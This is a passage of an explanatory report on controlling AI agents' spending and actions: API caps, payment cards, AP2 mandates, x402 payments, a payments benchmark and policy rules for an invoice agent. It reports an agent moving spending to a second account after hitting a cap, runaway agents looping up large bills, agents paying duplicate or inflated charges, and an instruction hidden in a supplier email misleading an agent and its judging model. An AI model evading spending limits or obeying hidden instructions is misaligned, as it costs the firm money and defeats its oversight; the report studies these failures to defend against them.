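The subscription limit was a hard cap on the subscription, but the agent had access to a second account, so the spending moved there. To cap the agent's total spending, a firm can send every call through one gateway that holds the only key and tracks all spending. InfoQ (2026) also recommends keys that expire quickly and permit only the actions a job requires.

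Spending limits on an API key also protect against thieves. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (2026) reports that thieves have used stolen access to run up bills of as much as $1 million. Such limits aren't always available. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, had no way to limit spending on its keys when it lost $600,000 of free credits to a thief, according to ITPro's *Hackers ran up a $600,000 AI bill after swiping API keys*.

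### Alerts, refills and late bills

An alert's usefulness depends on how fast an agent spends money. Ye and Tan describe a team that set up four research agents in late 2025. Two of them began asking each other for clarification and continued for eleven days, until the team received a bill for $47,000, or about $4,300 a day. If someone had read an alert on the first evening and stopped the agents, the team would have saved more than 90% of the money.

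Mandiant, a security firm owned by Google, reported a faster case. Help Net Security's *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* (2026) summarises Mandiant's account of an accounting agent that got into a loop and made more than 15,000 API calls in under an hour. The calls cost about $50,000, and the loop disrupted live business transactions. *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill* (Churchill, 2026), a blog post by a small company that runs agents itself, adds details that it credits to the same Mandiant report. A financial-services company was using the agent to reconcile its ledger. The agent came across a corrupted empty value, its formatting tool failed, and it kept trying to correct the record.

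The agent was spending more than $800 a minute, so if a manager had taken half an hour to read an alert, it would have spent about another $25,000 by then. A hard cap of $200 would have stopped it after about 60 calls, or roughly 15 seconds. The cap would have done less to protect the transactions, since Churchill says the agent could write directly to the billing databases and may have done harm there with its first few calls.

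An alert may also take much longer than half an hour to arrive. On Amazon's cloud service, AWS, a log records each call to a model within minutes, but the cost doesn't appear in the billing data until a day later, according to InfoQ. An agent that spent money as fast as the one in the ledger case could run up more than $1 million in that day. InfoQ recommends setting alerts on what agents do, such as starting servers or calling models, instead of waiting for the cost to appear.

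For the same reason, a cap shouldn't depend on billing data. Providers usually return a count of the tokens used with each answer, and software can immediately reconcile its reservations against that count. Khan notes that the count may be missing if the user cancels an answer partway through, and that his program doesn't verify the provider's figures. When the count is missing, it is safest to treat the whole reservation as spent until the bill arrives.

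Prepaid credit is a hard cap only if automatic refills are off, because the calls then stop when the credit runs out. Many people switch refills on to avoid interrupting their work, which removes the cap. The Codex user's account automatically charged the user's card three times. The user had also set a $600 spending limit for the organisation, but the July bill came to $812.47. This is one person's report of one bill, and it doesn't establish why the limit failed. The limit may have been only an alert, or it may have relied on figures that arrived too late.

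Khan is more confident about limits that providers enforce on their own servers, because code on the customer's side can't get around them. For firms that use AWS Bedrock, he recommends a setting that withdraws access when a session's spending crosses a threshold. But if that setting relies on the billing data that InfoQ describes, it could act a day late. The setting also can't limit one agent within a session or add up spending across several providers.

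The name of a setting is therefore a poor guide to whether it stops anything.

| Setting | What it limits | Does it limit the total bill? |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum output per call | The length of one answer | No, because the agent can make any number of calls |
| Maximum number of steps | How long one task can continue | Only loosely, because some steps cost far more than others |
| Alert | Nothing | No |
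| Prepaid credit | The money in the account | Yes, unless the account refills automatically |
| Provider's spending limit | Spending on an account, project or key | Only if the provider refuses calls at the limit, using up-to-date figures |
| Reservation at a gateway | All calls that pass through the gateway | Yes, if the estimates hold and the agent has no other key |

The manufacturer can test how its provider's limit works in an afternoon, for a few dollars. It would set a $5 limit on a test account, send calls until spending passes the limit, and check whether the next call fails. It should also run the test with many calls at once, and again with automatic refills switched on if it plans to use them.

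### How often agents overspend

Khan also searched the public issue trackers of 21 open-source projects, where users report faults, for cases of agents that had spent too much. He confirmed 63 cases between 2023 and 2026 and found 47 related entries, mostly requests for spending controls or admissions by a project's developers that it lacked them.

The catalogue can't be used to estimate the share of agents that overspend, because Khan chose projects partly for having reports of overspending and then searched them for words like "runaway" and "infinite loop". He acknowledges this and claims only that the problem recurs in many independent projects. As a check, he took 20 popular agent projects without regard to whether they had cost problems and found relevant reports in 12 of them, but this is the share of projects with reports, not the share of agents that overspend.

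The largest loss among the 63 cases was about $2,150, far below the $47,000 and $50,000 of the cases above. Most big losses are probably missing from public reports, since a bank is unlikely to describe its accident on a public website. The press does report some big losses, but it chooses them for their size. The manufacturer therefore can't use either kind of evidence to predict its losses in an ordinary year.

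The catalogue is more useful on causes. Of its 110 entries, 27 involve an agent that kept retrying something, as the ledger agent did. Another 22 involve costs that users couldn't properly see, 12 involve software with no spending limit at all, and 11 involve sub-agents. In six entries, the software silently dropped options that the user had set for the provider. A firm that set a spending limit through such an option would believe the limit was in place, even though the provider had never received it. These counts are rough, because two people who sorted the entries by cause agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.44, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance).

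Another 13 entries involve the growing amount of text that an agent reads as it works. At each step, an agent typically sends the model everything that has happened so far. If each step adds 5,000 tokens, the model reads 5,000k tokens at step k and 5,000 × n(n + 1)/2 tokens over n steps. Ten steps therefore use 275,000 tokens, or $0.83 at the prices above, while a hundred use about 25 million, or $76. Many providers lower these figures by charging less for text that the model has recently read, but the cost still rises much faster than the number of steps.

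Limiting an agent's steps does not guarantee a limit on its spending. Ye and Tan compared eight popular toolkits for building agents and found that all of them could limit steps and running time, but none offered a budget in money.

### What a cap costs in unfinished work

A cap that stops a runaway agent will also stop some agents that were about to finish. Nabi, Ul Alam and colleagues (2026) measured this over 5,835 runs in *Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?* They gave a model a short, faulty program. The model proposed a fix, received the number of hidden tests it passed, and could try again, up to ten times.

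In the main part of the experiment, the model attempted 136 such tasks four times under each of five conditions. The cap was 1,532 tokens, enough for about two attempts. Nabi and colleagues wanted to know what the cap did and whether telling the model about it helped. Any extra sentence in a model's instructions may change its behaviour, so they also tried a placebo, a sentence of similar length that said only that the task was one of a batch.

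| Condition | Tasks solved | Tokens per run | Tokens per solved task |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cap | 73.5% | 10,088 | 13,720 |
| No cap, but the instructions mention one | 76.5% | 9,281 | 12,136 |
| Cap, not mentioned | 53.5% | 630 | 1,179 |
| Cap, with the placebo sentence | 60.7% | 602 | 992 |
| Cap, mentioned in the instructions | 57.9% | 609 | 1,053 |

The cap reduced the share of tasks solved by 20 percentage points and the tokens used per solved task roughly twelvefold. Most of the saving probably came from stopping runs that were making no progress. The "no cap" runs also had a hidden limit of 40,000 tokens, and the 136 of 544 that reached it account for nearly all of that condition's failures.

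The cap's twelvefold saving came to 9,458 tokens per run, but it lost one solved task in every five runs. Solving each lost task would therefore have taken about 47,000 more tokens, or about 70 cents even at $15 per million tokens. That is worth spending if the firm would otherwise have to pay a programmer to find the fault. On these figures, a tight cap is a poor way to save money on small tasks, though a much looser one could still stop a runaway agent.

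Telling the model about the cap did not help. The share of tasks solved was 2.8 percentage points lower than with the placebo (95% confidence interval from 6.2 points lower to 0.7 points higher). Under a tighter cap of about one attempt, it was 4.2 points lower. Updating the model after every attempt on how many tokens it had left made no difference.

The model solved 4.4 points more when the instructions mentioned the cap than when they had no added sentence, so without the placebo, mentioning the cap would have seemed to help. The placebo, an irrelevant sentence, produced a larger gain of 7.2 points. Nabi and colleagues tried only one such sentence, so they can't tell whether any sentence would have had the same effect or whether the model responded to being told it was part of an evaluation.

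These results can't show how a frontier model would behave. The main model tested was an open one with 30 billion parameters, compressed to run on ordinary processors. The other was much smaller, and solved 11.1% of its tasks without a cap and none with a cap. Nabi and colleagues had planned to test a frontier model on faults in full-sized software projects, but dropped the test because they had no budget for cloud computing.

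A stronger model might solve most tasks at the first attempt, so the cap would do little harm. Something similar happened in an early trial where the model received fuller feedback on its mistakes and solved 26 of 27 tasks, mostly in a single call. But in a large project, an agent has to use many tokens exploring before it changes anything, and a cap might stop it before it starts the repair. A stronger model might also make better use of knowing its budget.

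The level of the cap clearly mattered for the main model. On a separate set of 18 tasks, it solved 63.0% with enough tokens for one attempt, 70.8% with enough for two and 82.4% with enough for four. Choosing the level in advance was difficult even for the experimenters. Under their first rule, the medium cap was too small for a single call on seven of eleven trial tasks, and they had to replace it. They also cite research in which the same coding task took up to thirty times as many tokens on one run as on another, so a cap at two or three times the usual number of tokens could stop many runs that were working properly.

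A cap on each task also disrupts less work than a daily cap when the agent gets stuck. Suppose the manufacturer's agent normally spends $0.50 on an invoice and gets stuck on one with a corrupted record. With only the daily cap, it spends the whole $200 on that invoice, and every other supplier waits until the next day. If each invoice also has a cap of $15, thirty times the usual cost, the software stops work on the corrupted one and passes it to a clerk, and the agent goes on to the next.

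## Limits on what an agent may buy

Suppose the manufacturer's maintenance manager tells a purchasing agent to buy 20 bearings of a certain size for the packing line. They must cost no more than $500 in total and arrive by Friday. A cap on model use won't stop the agent from buying the wrong bearings. A limit in the payment system might, but only if the software that applies the limit receives the relevant details of the order.

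### From instruction to settlement

The agent searches several online shops, picks one that charges $22 a bearing and fills a basket worth $440. If the agent pays by card, the shop's payment request goes to the company that issued the card, with the amount, the currency, the seller's identity and a code for the seller's type of business. The issuer's software compares these details with the card's limits and approves or declines the payment. If the software approves it, the money reaches the seller later, at settlement, and the bearings usually arrive after that.

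The payment request normally doesn't include the bearings' size, quantity or delivery date, so at this point the software can enforce the manager's $500 limit but not the rest of the instruction.

### Cards for agents

The payments company Stripe lets firms create virtual cards for their agents. According to Stripe's *Issuing for agents*, a firm can restrict a card to certain types of business and limit spending per transaction or over a rolling period. A travel-booking agent's card, for example, could work at airlines and hotels but not at restaurants. Stripe also offers cards that stop working after a single task. A firm can also restrict a card to named sellers, as Checkout.com's *Card controls* (2025) describes, or combine controls to allow, say, €500 a month at food businesses.

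A category code describes the seller, and a shop that sells bearings may also sell power tools and office chairs. If the agent bought a $440 chair there, the payment would pass the same checks as a payment for bearings.

Card limits also have gaps that a finance department might not expect. Stripe's *Spending controls* warns that a spending limit for one category doesn't block the others. With a $500 limit on industrial supplies, the agent could still spend $2,000 on electronics unless the firm also blocked that category. Sellers can add tips and fees after the issuer has approved a payment, which may take the total over the limit.

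### Signed mandates

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) can enforce more of the manager's instruction. Google launched it in 2025 with support from more than 60 firms, including Mastercard and PayPal, according to PYMNTS's *Google Unveils a Payment Protocol for AI-Driven Commerce*. AP2 uses signed records called mandates to set out what an agent may buy, and leaves the payment itself to a card or another method.

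AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* sets out the steps for a purchase that nobody watches:

1. The agent drafts the conditions of the purchase, and the manager reads them on a screen that no language model controls.
2. The manager signs two "open" mandates, one for the basket and one for the payment. Only this agent can use them.
3. The agent fills a basket and the seller signs it. The agent then signs "closed" mandates for that exact basket.
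4. The seller checks the basket against the first open mandate. The company that supplies the card details, and the card network if there is one, check the payment against the second.
5. The seller and its payment processor return signed receipts.

In the documentation's example, the open mandates let the agent buy one pair of limited-edition gold trainers, in women's size 9, from one shop for up to $200, and the agent's basket comes to $199. The mandates expire after an hour. According to AP2's *Payment Mandate*, the payment mandate can also limit the dates, frequency, number and total value of the agent's payments.

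The manager could list the product numbers of suitable bearings and the quantity, and a basket with the wrong size would then fail the check in AP2's *Checkout Mandate*. But the seller runs this check on its own basket, so the check protects better against a confused agent than against a dishonest seller. It also works only if the manager knows the product numbers in advance, and a manager who asks the agent to find a substitute for a discontinued bearing may have none to list. Under AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*, a seller who is unsure what the buyer wants can require a person to confirm the purchase.

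Limits on total spending and number of uses require someone to keep a record of earlier payments. AP2 defines how to add up these payments, but the companies that check mandates have to do it. Farigate, a small company whose software verifies mandates, records these two limits but does not yet enforce them. A firm that signs a mandate limited to ten payments and $1,000 in total should therefore ask who tracks the payments made under it.

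An organisation should also test which units the spending limit uses. AP2 defines the maximum payment in cents, but one of its examples gives a maximum of 100.50, which makes sense only in dollars. If two companies interpreted the field differently, a $100 limit could become $1 or $10,000.

### Paying per web request

An agent may also need to buy data, such as today's steel price, from a website it has never used. The x402 standard, developed by the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, lets the agent pay without opening an account. In July 2026 the Linux Foundation (2026), which looks after many open software projects, launched a body with 40 members to run the standard.

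The agent requests a page, and the website's server replies with a price and a payment address. The agent's wallet software signs a payment for that amount and sends the request again. A service called a facilitator checks the payment and transfers the money, usually in a stablecoin such as USDC, a digital token designed to stay worth one dollar. In the x402 specification's example, the page costs one cent and the signed payment is valid for 65 seconds.

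The facilitator verifies the signature, the time window and the wallet's balance, and checks that the amount and recipient match the seller's request. It doesn't check whether the request was fair. If a seller lists a page at one cent and then asks for $5, a $5 payment passes every check. Each signed payment contains a number that works only once, which stops anyone from collecting the same payment twice. The seller can still ask for a second payment, and if the agent agrees, its wallet signs a new one with a new number.

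The specification leaves budgets to the buyer's own software, so a firm must add its own cumulative limit. In the version of x402 that Fireblocks' *x402 concepts* calls "upto", the agent authorises a maximum and the facilitator can take any amount up to it. The firm's running total should include the whole maximum until the firm learns the actual charge, as a usage counter reserves the estimated cost of a model call.

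| | Agent card | AP2 mandate | x402 payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount | Limit per transaction | Range per payment | Must match the seller's price |
| Seller | Named sellers or types of business | Named sellers | Address in the seller's request |
| Item | Not checked | Product numbers and quantities, which the seller checks | Not checked against the buyer's instructions |
| Expiry | When the card expires or the firm cancels it | Time limit in the mandate | Often about a minute |
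| Number of uses | One, for a single-use card | Set in the mandate, if somebody counts | One per signed payment |
| Running total | Rolling limit | Set in the mandate, if somebody adds up | Left to the buyer's software |

A firm can combine these systems, for example by using an AP2 mandate to authorise a card payment or an x402 payment. For the bearings, the manager might want both a single-use card with a $500 limit and a mandate that names the product.

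### Which payments a firm can get back

A cardholder can dispute a card payment with the bank that issued the card. The bank investigates and, if it agrees, can reverse the payment, which is called a chargeback. Plasma's *Do Stablecoin Payments Have Chargebacks?* lists unauthorised payments, services that never arrived and incorrect bills as the common reasons for a dispute. If the agent ordered the wrong bearings and the seller delivered what it ordered, none of these clearly applies. The manufacturer would probably have to rely on the seller's returns policy.

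The basic kind of x402 payment is irreversible, according to the x402 FAQ, so the buyer gets a refund only if the seller chooses to give one. The same is true of the Machine Payments Protocol (MPP), a rival standard. MPP's *Refunds* says the protocol has no refund procedure of its own and the seller sends the money back directly. Sending a payment to somebody's card is different from buying something with a card. TabaPay's *Exceptions Handling for Push Payments* warns that the sender can't recall such a payment when it is instant, and that the receiving bank doesn't have to return it.

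For very small payments, having no way to dispute a charge matters less than it seems to. Spark's *x402* cites figures from Coinbase of 165 million x402 payments by April 2026, worth about $50 million in all, or an average of 30 cents each. Nobody would spend an hour disputing a 30-cent payment even if the system allowed it. The firm needs a limit on total spending, and the simplest is to keep little money in the wallet and leave automatic refills off.

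When an agent orders $10,000 of goods from an unfamiliar supplier, the right to dispute the payment could protect the firm more than any of the limits. A firm might therefore let its agent use x402 to buy data but require it to pay for goods by card.

### Within the limit but outside the purpose

PYMNTS's *AI Agents Put Corporate Card Spending Rules to the Test* (2026) describes a company that approves renewing a contract with a named supplier. Its agent then finds a cheaper quote from another supplier. The price is well within the card's limit, but the company never approved the new supplier and may have had reasons for its choice that the agent didn't know about. A card restricted to the named supplier would decline a payment to the new one.

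In *Governance of Delegated Authority Problem Space Report*, a draft for the Decentralized Identity Foundation (an industry group that develops identity standards), Bucci and Lu point out that a technical permission leaves out many of the conditions and purposes behind it. A human buyer who was unsure whether the firm would accept a different brand of bearing could ask, but an agent might buy it without asking if its permissions allow the purchase.

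An agent buying the bearings could waste the manufacturer's money without breaking the $500 per-transaction limit. It could buy the wrong size for $440, or pay $490 for bearings that the same shop lists at $440. It could also pay for the order twice, unless the card works only once or has a cumulative limit that the second payment would exceed.

Many small payments are harder to notice than one large one. Extra security checks often don't apply to them, and in one study that PYMNTS cites, 61% of firms reserved real-time identity checks for large or risky payments. A cumulative limit helps only if it covers all sellers together. Dakota, a payments software company, warns in its documentation that when each payee has its own budget, adding a payee adds a budget. With five approved data sellers at $1,000 a month each, the agent can spend $5,000 a month. Adding a sixth raises that to $6,000,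 even though nobody decided to increase the agent's total budget. Dakota therefore requires a limit on the total before a customer can add a payee.

### Twelve models and some dishonest sellers

*Agent Money Benchmark* (Chen, Hsieh and Fu, 2026) tested how well agents avoid such mistakes by themselves. It gave 12 models the same 80 payment tasks, such as working out the combined value of two companies. The agents had to buy share-price data and company filings from simulated sellers, keep to a budget and submit an expense report. They paid through x402 in real USDC, though one typical task cost only three cents. Some sellers tried to cheat by quoting more than the list price or charging again for data the agent had already bought.

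Of the 960 runs, 175 failed. The agents succeeded in 93.8% of the runs that mainly tested whether they could get the data they needed within a budget, but in only 65.7% of the adversarial runs, where the main difficulty was a trap. When a seller asked them to pay again for the same data, they did so in 52 of 108 cases. They accepted inflated prices less often, in 60 of 343 cases.

Staying within budget did not reliably predict whether an agent could deal with dishonest sellers. Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed all 27 budget tasks but only 7 of the 26 adversarial ones. It agreed to all nine repeat charges it encountered, while Claude Opus 5.5, from the same company, refused all nine. Gemini 4 Argon, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 each passed 79 of the 80 tasks and made no payment or budget errors, while GPT-6 Luna passed 36 tasks.

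This is good evidence that a firm should test the particular model it plans to use, but weaker evidence of how often that model would make mistakes with the firm's money. Each model attempted each task only once, and even with no money errors in 80 runs, the true error rate could be as high as about 4%. The sums were tiny and the traps were deliberate, so the failure rates are a poor guide to how often models would fail with ordinary suppliers. Chen, Hsieh and Fu also work for BlockRun, which runs the gateway they used to access the models and may benefit if more firms let agents spend money.

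Chen and colleagues also estimate that the models wasted between $21.0 and $70.8 of every $100, but very little of this went to dishonest sellers. The estimate includes the cost of running the model, and a single duplicate charge of $0.001 makes the whole cost of a payment run count as waste. It also includes a second set of tasks, in which the models answered research questions using live data, and an answer that earned 80% of the marks counts as 20% waste. Running Claude Fable 5.2 on the research questions accounts for more than $19 of its $21.

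### Checking receipts and prices

Chen and colleagues recommend checking receipts and prices before each payment. Software outside the model can do both, because it only has to compare records.

For a receipt check, the software looks for an earlier payment for the same thing and holds the new one if it finds one. For a price check, it compares the price with the seller's list price, the purchase order or the last price the firm paid, and holds the payment if the price is more than, say, 5% higher.

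The benchmark gives some idea of how many failures such checks could catch. Chen and colleagues assigned each failed run one main cause. The last column below is an assessment of what would have caught the failure.

| Main cause of failure | Runs | What could catch it |
|---|---|---|
| Paid twice | 55 | Receipt check |
| Paid more than the list price | 55 | Price check |
| Expired quote or unapproved seller | 10 | Date check or list of approved sellers |
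| Wrong expense report | 10 | Software that adds up the receipts |
| Wrong, untraceable or missing data | 12 | Delivery check for some, judgement for others |
| Wrong final answer | 25 | Judgement, or a separate calculation |
| Did not finish | 8 | No payment check |

Receipt and price checks would address 110 of the 175 failures, or 63%. If all those runs had then succeeded, the overall success rate would have risen from 81.8% to 93.2%. The real improvement would probably be smaller, because when the software refuses a payment, the agent still needs the data and might not find another seller.

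Refusing a payment can also cost more than making it. In one task, Sonnet and Opus had each made 12 purchases at $0.001 when a seller asked them to pay again for a company filing. Sonnet paid again and failed the task, having spent $0.013 in total. Opus refused, bought the filing elsewhere for $0.010 and passed, having spent $0.022. If the prices had been a million times higher, avoiding the duplicate payment would have cost the client an extra $9,000. At those prices, it would be better for the software to hold the payment while somebody asks the seller about the first payment.

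A receipt check must also recognise legitimate repeat orders. If the manufacturer buys the same boxes from the same supplier every week, a check that compares only the seller and the item would hold almost every order. The usual solution is to link each payment to a purchase order and allow it only if that order is still unpaid. This works as long as the agent can't create purchase orders itself. Otherwise, it could open a second order for the same goods, and the check would allow both payments.

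The price check doesn't catch every overcharge. A supplier that discovers the 5% tolerance can charge 4% too much on every order, which comes to $8,000 a year on $200,000 of purchases. The check also fails if the seller raises the list price along with the quote, and custom-made parts may have no list price. Comparing quotes from several sellers would help in both of these cases, but it takes longer and may not be worth it for a $40 purchase.

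The checks must run before the money leaves. For card payments, the firm can use a Stripe service that lets its own software approve or decline each transaction as it happens. The manufacturer could record the purchase order number when it creates the card, then compare the order with the payment request. With x402, the check has to run before the wallet signs, because x402 has no later stage for recovering the money.

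### Purchases that pass every check

Some purchases are a waste of money even though the item, price and seller are all correct. In the research part of the benchmark, GLM 5.3 and GPT-6 Luna each bought the same hourly price data for $0.0075. GLM's answer scored 87 out of 100. Luna's scored zero, because the prices it reported failed a required check. The two purchases were identical, so no limit on payments could have allowed one and blocked the other. (Another model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, marked the answers and was also one of the 12 models in the test, but Chen and colleagues reviewed every score by hand.)

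Buying more data didn't necessarily help. Asked whether a price difference between markets offered a profit after fees, GPT-6 Astra spent $0.022 on three purchases and scored 81. DeepSeek V4 Pro spent $0.060 on eight and never submitted an answer. A tighter budget would have reduced DeepSeek's spending, but a cap of $0.020 would also have blocked Astra's last purchase.

The same difficulty arises with the bearings. The agent may buy the right 20 at the list price from an approved seller, but for a packing line that the manufacturer plans to scrap next month. To catch this, somebody has to know about the plan and connect it with the order. For small purchases, it may be cheaper to accept some waste and check a sample every month or so to see whether anyone has used what the agent bought.

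## Rules on which actions an agent may take

Besides paying suppliers, the invoice agent corrects their records, answers their emails and disputes their charges. A limit on payments covers none of these other actions, so the manufacturer needs policy rules to limit them.

### One proposed action

Suppose the agent wants to pay a packaging supplier $2,400. It sends a request that names the tool and fills in its arguments: the supplier, the invoice, the amount and the bank account. The software that receives the request goes through five steps:

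1. **Identify the agent and its principal.** The login credentials show which agent is making the request and whom it acts for, here the accounts-payable manager.
2. **Read the action.** The software reads the tool's name and the arguments, and ignores any explanation the agent has added.
3. **Look up the facts.** It fetches the purchase order, the supplier's bank account on file and the agent's earlier payments.
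4. **Apply the rules.** Each rule returns "allow", "block" or "ask a person", and the strictest answer wins.
5. **Act and record.** The software makes the payment, refuses it or holds it for a person, and logs the decision with its reason.

The facts in step 3 can't come from the agent. If the software relied on the agent's claim that an order existed, the agent could pass the check with an order that didn't exist. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) describes a program that turns a written policy into rules of this kind. The rules rely on the results of earlier tool calls and on what the user has said, never on the model's claims.

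The firm also has to decide what happens to an action when the check itself breaks down. Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, let the action through if a rule crashes, so that faulty code doesn't block sound work. Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, argue for blocking the action wherever regulators require guarantees. For supplier payments, blocking seems clearly better, because most suppliers can wait an hour for their money.

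### Three rules and three requests

The manufacturer might start with these rules:

- **Amount.** Send a payment to a person if it exceeds $10,000 or differs from the unpaid purchase order by more than 2%.
- **Recipient.** Block a payment to any bank account that isn't on file for that supplier.
- **Promise.** Send an email to a person if it commits the firm to anything that isn't already in the order or contract.

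In a normal request, a supplier whose $2,400 invoice matches its order asks when the money will arrive. The agent proposes to pay the invoice and reply "on Friday".

A haulage company bills $9,800 for a $9,400 order, explains that the difference is a fuel surcharge, and asks the manufacturer to accept the surcharge from now on. The agent proposes to pay the bill and agree to the continuing surcharge.

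The harmful invoice, for $8,000, is forged. The forger has copied the details of a real unpaid order and writes that the supplier has changed banks. The agent proposes to pay the money into the new account and thank the supplier for the update.

| Rule | Normal | Odd | Harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount | Allow | Ask a person (4.3% over the order) | Allow |
| Recipient | Allow | Allow | Block |
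| Promise | Allow | Ask a person | Allow |

The forged invoice passes two of the three rules, because the amount is right and a thank-you note doesn't commit the firm to anything. The recipient rule blocks it, but would also block an invoice from an honest supplier that had changed banks, which would have to wait until somebody phoned to confirm the new account. The haulage company's request is probably legitimate, and a person who knows the contract could settle it in a few minutes.

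### Exact rules

The amount and recipient rules are exact because they compare values the firm already holds, so the same request always gets the same result. The same is true of rules about roles, such as one that lets only the purchasing department's agent open an order.

Reddy and colleagues tested exact rules at a simulated airline's customer-service desk. The agent had a written policy, but the booking system would carry out any properly formed request, including ones the policy forbade. The researchers added four rules in front of the system, one of which blocked a cancellation unless the fare, timing and insurance allowed it. The share of tasks that GPT-4o mini completed correctly rose from 29.6% to 42.0%, and a repeat with three times as many runs gave almost the same gain. A stronger model, GPT-5.2, improved from 61.2% to 71.6%, though they ran that comparison only once.

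Nearly all of the smaller model's gain came from the cancellation rule. It blocked 161 actions across the runs that Reddy and colleagues audited, and every block was correct. A rule on baggage allowances blocked 42 actions, and two of those blocks were correct. The two rules are equally exact, which illustrates a warning in *ToolGuardian* (2026) that a deterministic rule isn't necessarily correct.

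Mistakes can enter when somebody turns a written policy into code. Yu and colleagues had a language model do this for the same airline and for a shop, and then checked the candidate rules mechanically. The check repaired or rejected 37% of the airline's rules and 13% of the shop's. The policy told agents to authenticate the customer before doing anything else. This became a rule that blocked every tool until the customer had logged in, including the two tools that perform the login. Once the faulty rules were out of the way, the share of record-changing actions that broke the airline's policy fell from 66.3% to 2.6%. (Yu and colleagues all work for Corners, the company that developed the program.)

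Even a rule that works as intended may be too strict. In simulated banking tasks, one rule allowed payments only to people the user had named or paid before. It blocked payment of a legitimate bill because the account number appeared only on the bill. In accounts payable, such a rule would block every new supplier's first invoice, so a person needs a way to add suppliers to the list of allowed payees.

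The benefit of a rule depends on how often the agent would otherwise do what the rule forbids. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026) tested agents on customer-record tasks that prohibited certain actions or changes. The agents respected all the restrictions in 91.2% of 2,640 trials, a far better record than the airline agent's. The benefit also depends on what the business software already checks. When Reddy and colleagues added rules to a simulated shop whose tools already refused most forbidden requests, success did not improve.

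### Rules that need judgement

Exact comparisons cannot fully enforce the promise rule. A check for the word "accept" would miss "We can live with 6% from January", which commits the firm to a price rise, and would wrongly flag "I can't accept this". A person or a model has to judge what a sentence means and whether the agent had the authority to write it. Thoughtworks, a technology consultancy, suggests using language software in this way to scan draft contracts for forbidden terms such as unlimited liability.

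Using a model to judge an agent's actions adds delay and expense. Yu and colleagues rebuilt an earlier design in which a model reads the whole conversation before each change to a record, and found that tasks took 74% longer on average. Their exact rules take microseconds. The judging model can also be wrong. It reads the supplier's email, so an instruction hidden there might mislead both it and the agent.

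A firm can often replace part of a rule that requires judgement with an exact one. The manufacturer could let its agent send three fixed replies by itself: a payment date, a request for a missing document and a notice that an invoice is in dispute. Any other reply would wait for a person. This would delay a lot of harmless correspondence, but the agent could no longer accept a price rise by email, however it interpreted the supplier's message.

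### More certainty for more serious actions

If a rule returns a probability, the firm has to decide how high the probability must be before the agent may act. Armesto and Kolb (2026), in *Toward a Science of Intent*, use the term "delegation envelope" for the set of actions an agent may take without asking. An action is inside the envelope if it does what the person asked for, rests on acceptable evidence, follows a permitted method and is within the agent's authority. When nobody can be certain of all this, an action *a* with severity R(a) is inside the envelope if

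Pr(all four conditions hold) ≥ α(R(a))

where α is the required certainty, which never falls as severity rises. In their example, an agent rebooks a business trip after a meeting has moved. It may act alone if the trip is domestic, the cabin is the same and the fare rises by no more than $200. For an international trip, it has to ask.

Armesto and Kolb haven't tested the idea, and they leave the choice of α to the organisation, which could choose it by comparing costs. Suppose a person's review costs c and always gives the right answer, while an unauthorised action costs L. If the action is authorised with probability p, acting without a review is cheaper on average when (1 − p)L < c, so the required certainty is 1 − c/L.

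| Action | Cost if unauthorised (L) | Required certainty, if a review costs $5 |
|---|---|---|
| Give a supplier a payment date | $50 | 90% |
| Make a typical payment | $1,000 | 99.5% |
| Accept a 6% rise on $500,000 of purchases | $30,000 | 99.98% |

Showing that a model was right about promises 99.98% of the time would take tens of thousands of checked examples, which the manufacturer doesn't have. Any email that accepts a price rise should therefore need a person's approval, however confident the model appears. Kaptein and colleagues concede that the scores in their company's software indicate how serious a concern is and are not yet measured probabilities.

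### Harmless steps that combine into a breach

A rule that checks one action at a time can miss harm caused by a combination of actions. The invoice agent is allowed to read a supplier's price list, because it needs the prices to check invoices, and it is also allowed to write to other suppliers. Each action is harmless on its own, but if the agent reads the list and then writes to that supplier's competitor, it may reveal confidential prices.

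Kaptein and colleagues therefore propose "policies on paths", where a path is everything the agent has done so far in a task. They write each policy as a function

π(A, P, s*, Σ)

where A is the agent, P is its path, s* is the action it proposes and Σ is information shared across all the firm's agents, such as which of them have seen confidential data. The result is a number between 0 and 1, the probability that the action would break the policy. Ordinary access permissions are a special case that uses only the agent's identity and the type of action.

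The software can store a few facts and update them as the agent works, instead of rereading the whole path before every step. In one example policy, it stores the highest sensitivity of any data the agent has read and scores each message to an outsider accordingly. If sensitivity runs from 0 to 10 and the price list is rated 6, every later email to a supplier scores 0.6, even if it says only "thank you". This would soon stop an invoice agent from writing to anyone. The manufacturer could reset the score after each invoice, as long as the agent starts the next one with none of the earlier text in its context.

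Some combinations are easier to handle. If the agent pays an $18,000 invoice in two parts of $9,000, each payment is under the $10,000 limit, so the limit should apply to the total paid on an invoice. In Armesto and Kolb's example, a firm may let the same person draft and approve payments, but not approve a payment they drafted.

Agents are also bad at following rules about the order of steps on their own. *AgentLTL* (2026) found that every model it tested complied less with these rules than with any other kind. Blocking a wrong step and warning the agent improved compliance for five of seven models. Ending the task after a violation was the worst setting for four of the seven, because it gave them no chance to correct the mistake. A firm should probably tell the agent why an action failed and let it try again, with a cap on the number of attempts.

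### Rules that block sound work

Each action may have to pass many rules. Kaptein and colleagues combine the scores from all of them into

v = 1 − ∏(1 − πⱼ)

where πⱼ is the score from rule j, and v is the probability that the action breaks at least one rule. If 20 rules each score an action at 2%, then v = 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33%. A firm that blocks everything above 30% would block this action, although no single rule found much wrong with it. Kaptein and colleagues warn about this effect. They recommend running a new rule for a while in a mode that only logs its scores, to see what it would have blocked.

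The 33% is right only if the possible breaches are independent. If all 20 rules are reacting to the same thing, such as an unfamiliar supplier, the chance of a breach may be only 2%. If no two breaches can happen together, it is 40%. The formula gives 33% in all three cases because it uses only the scores.

An action that passes an exact rule gets a score of zero, so adding exact rules doesn't build up its score in this way, but it does stop more sound actions by mistake. If each of 20 exact rules wrongly stops 2% of sound payments, independently of the others, together they stop about a third of them. For the manufacturer, that would be about 660 payments a month.

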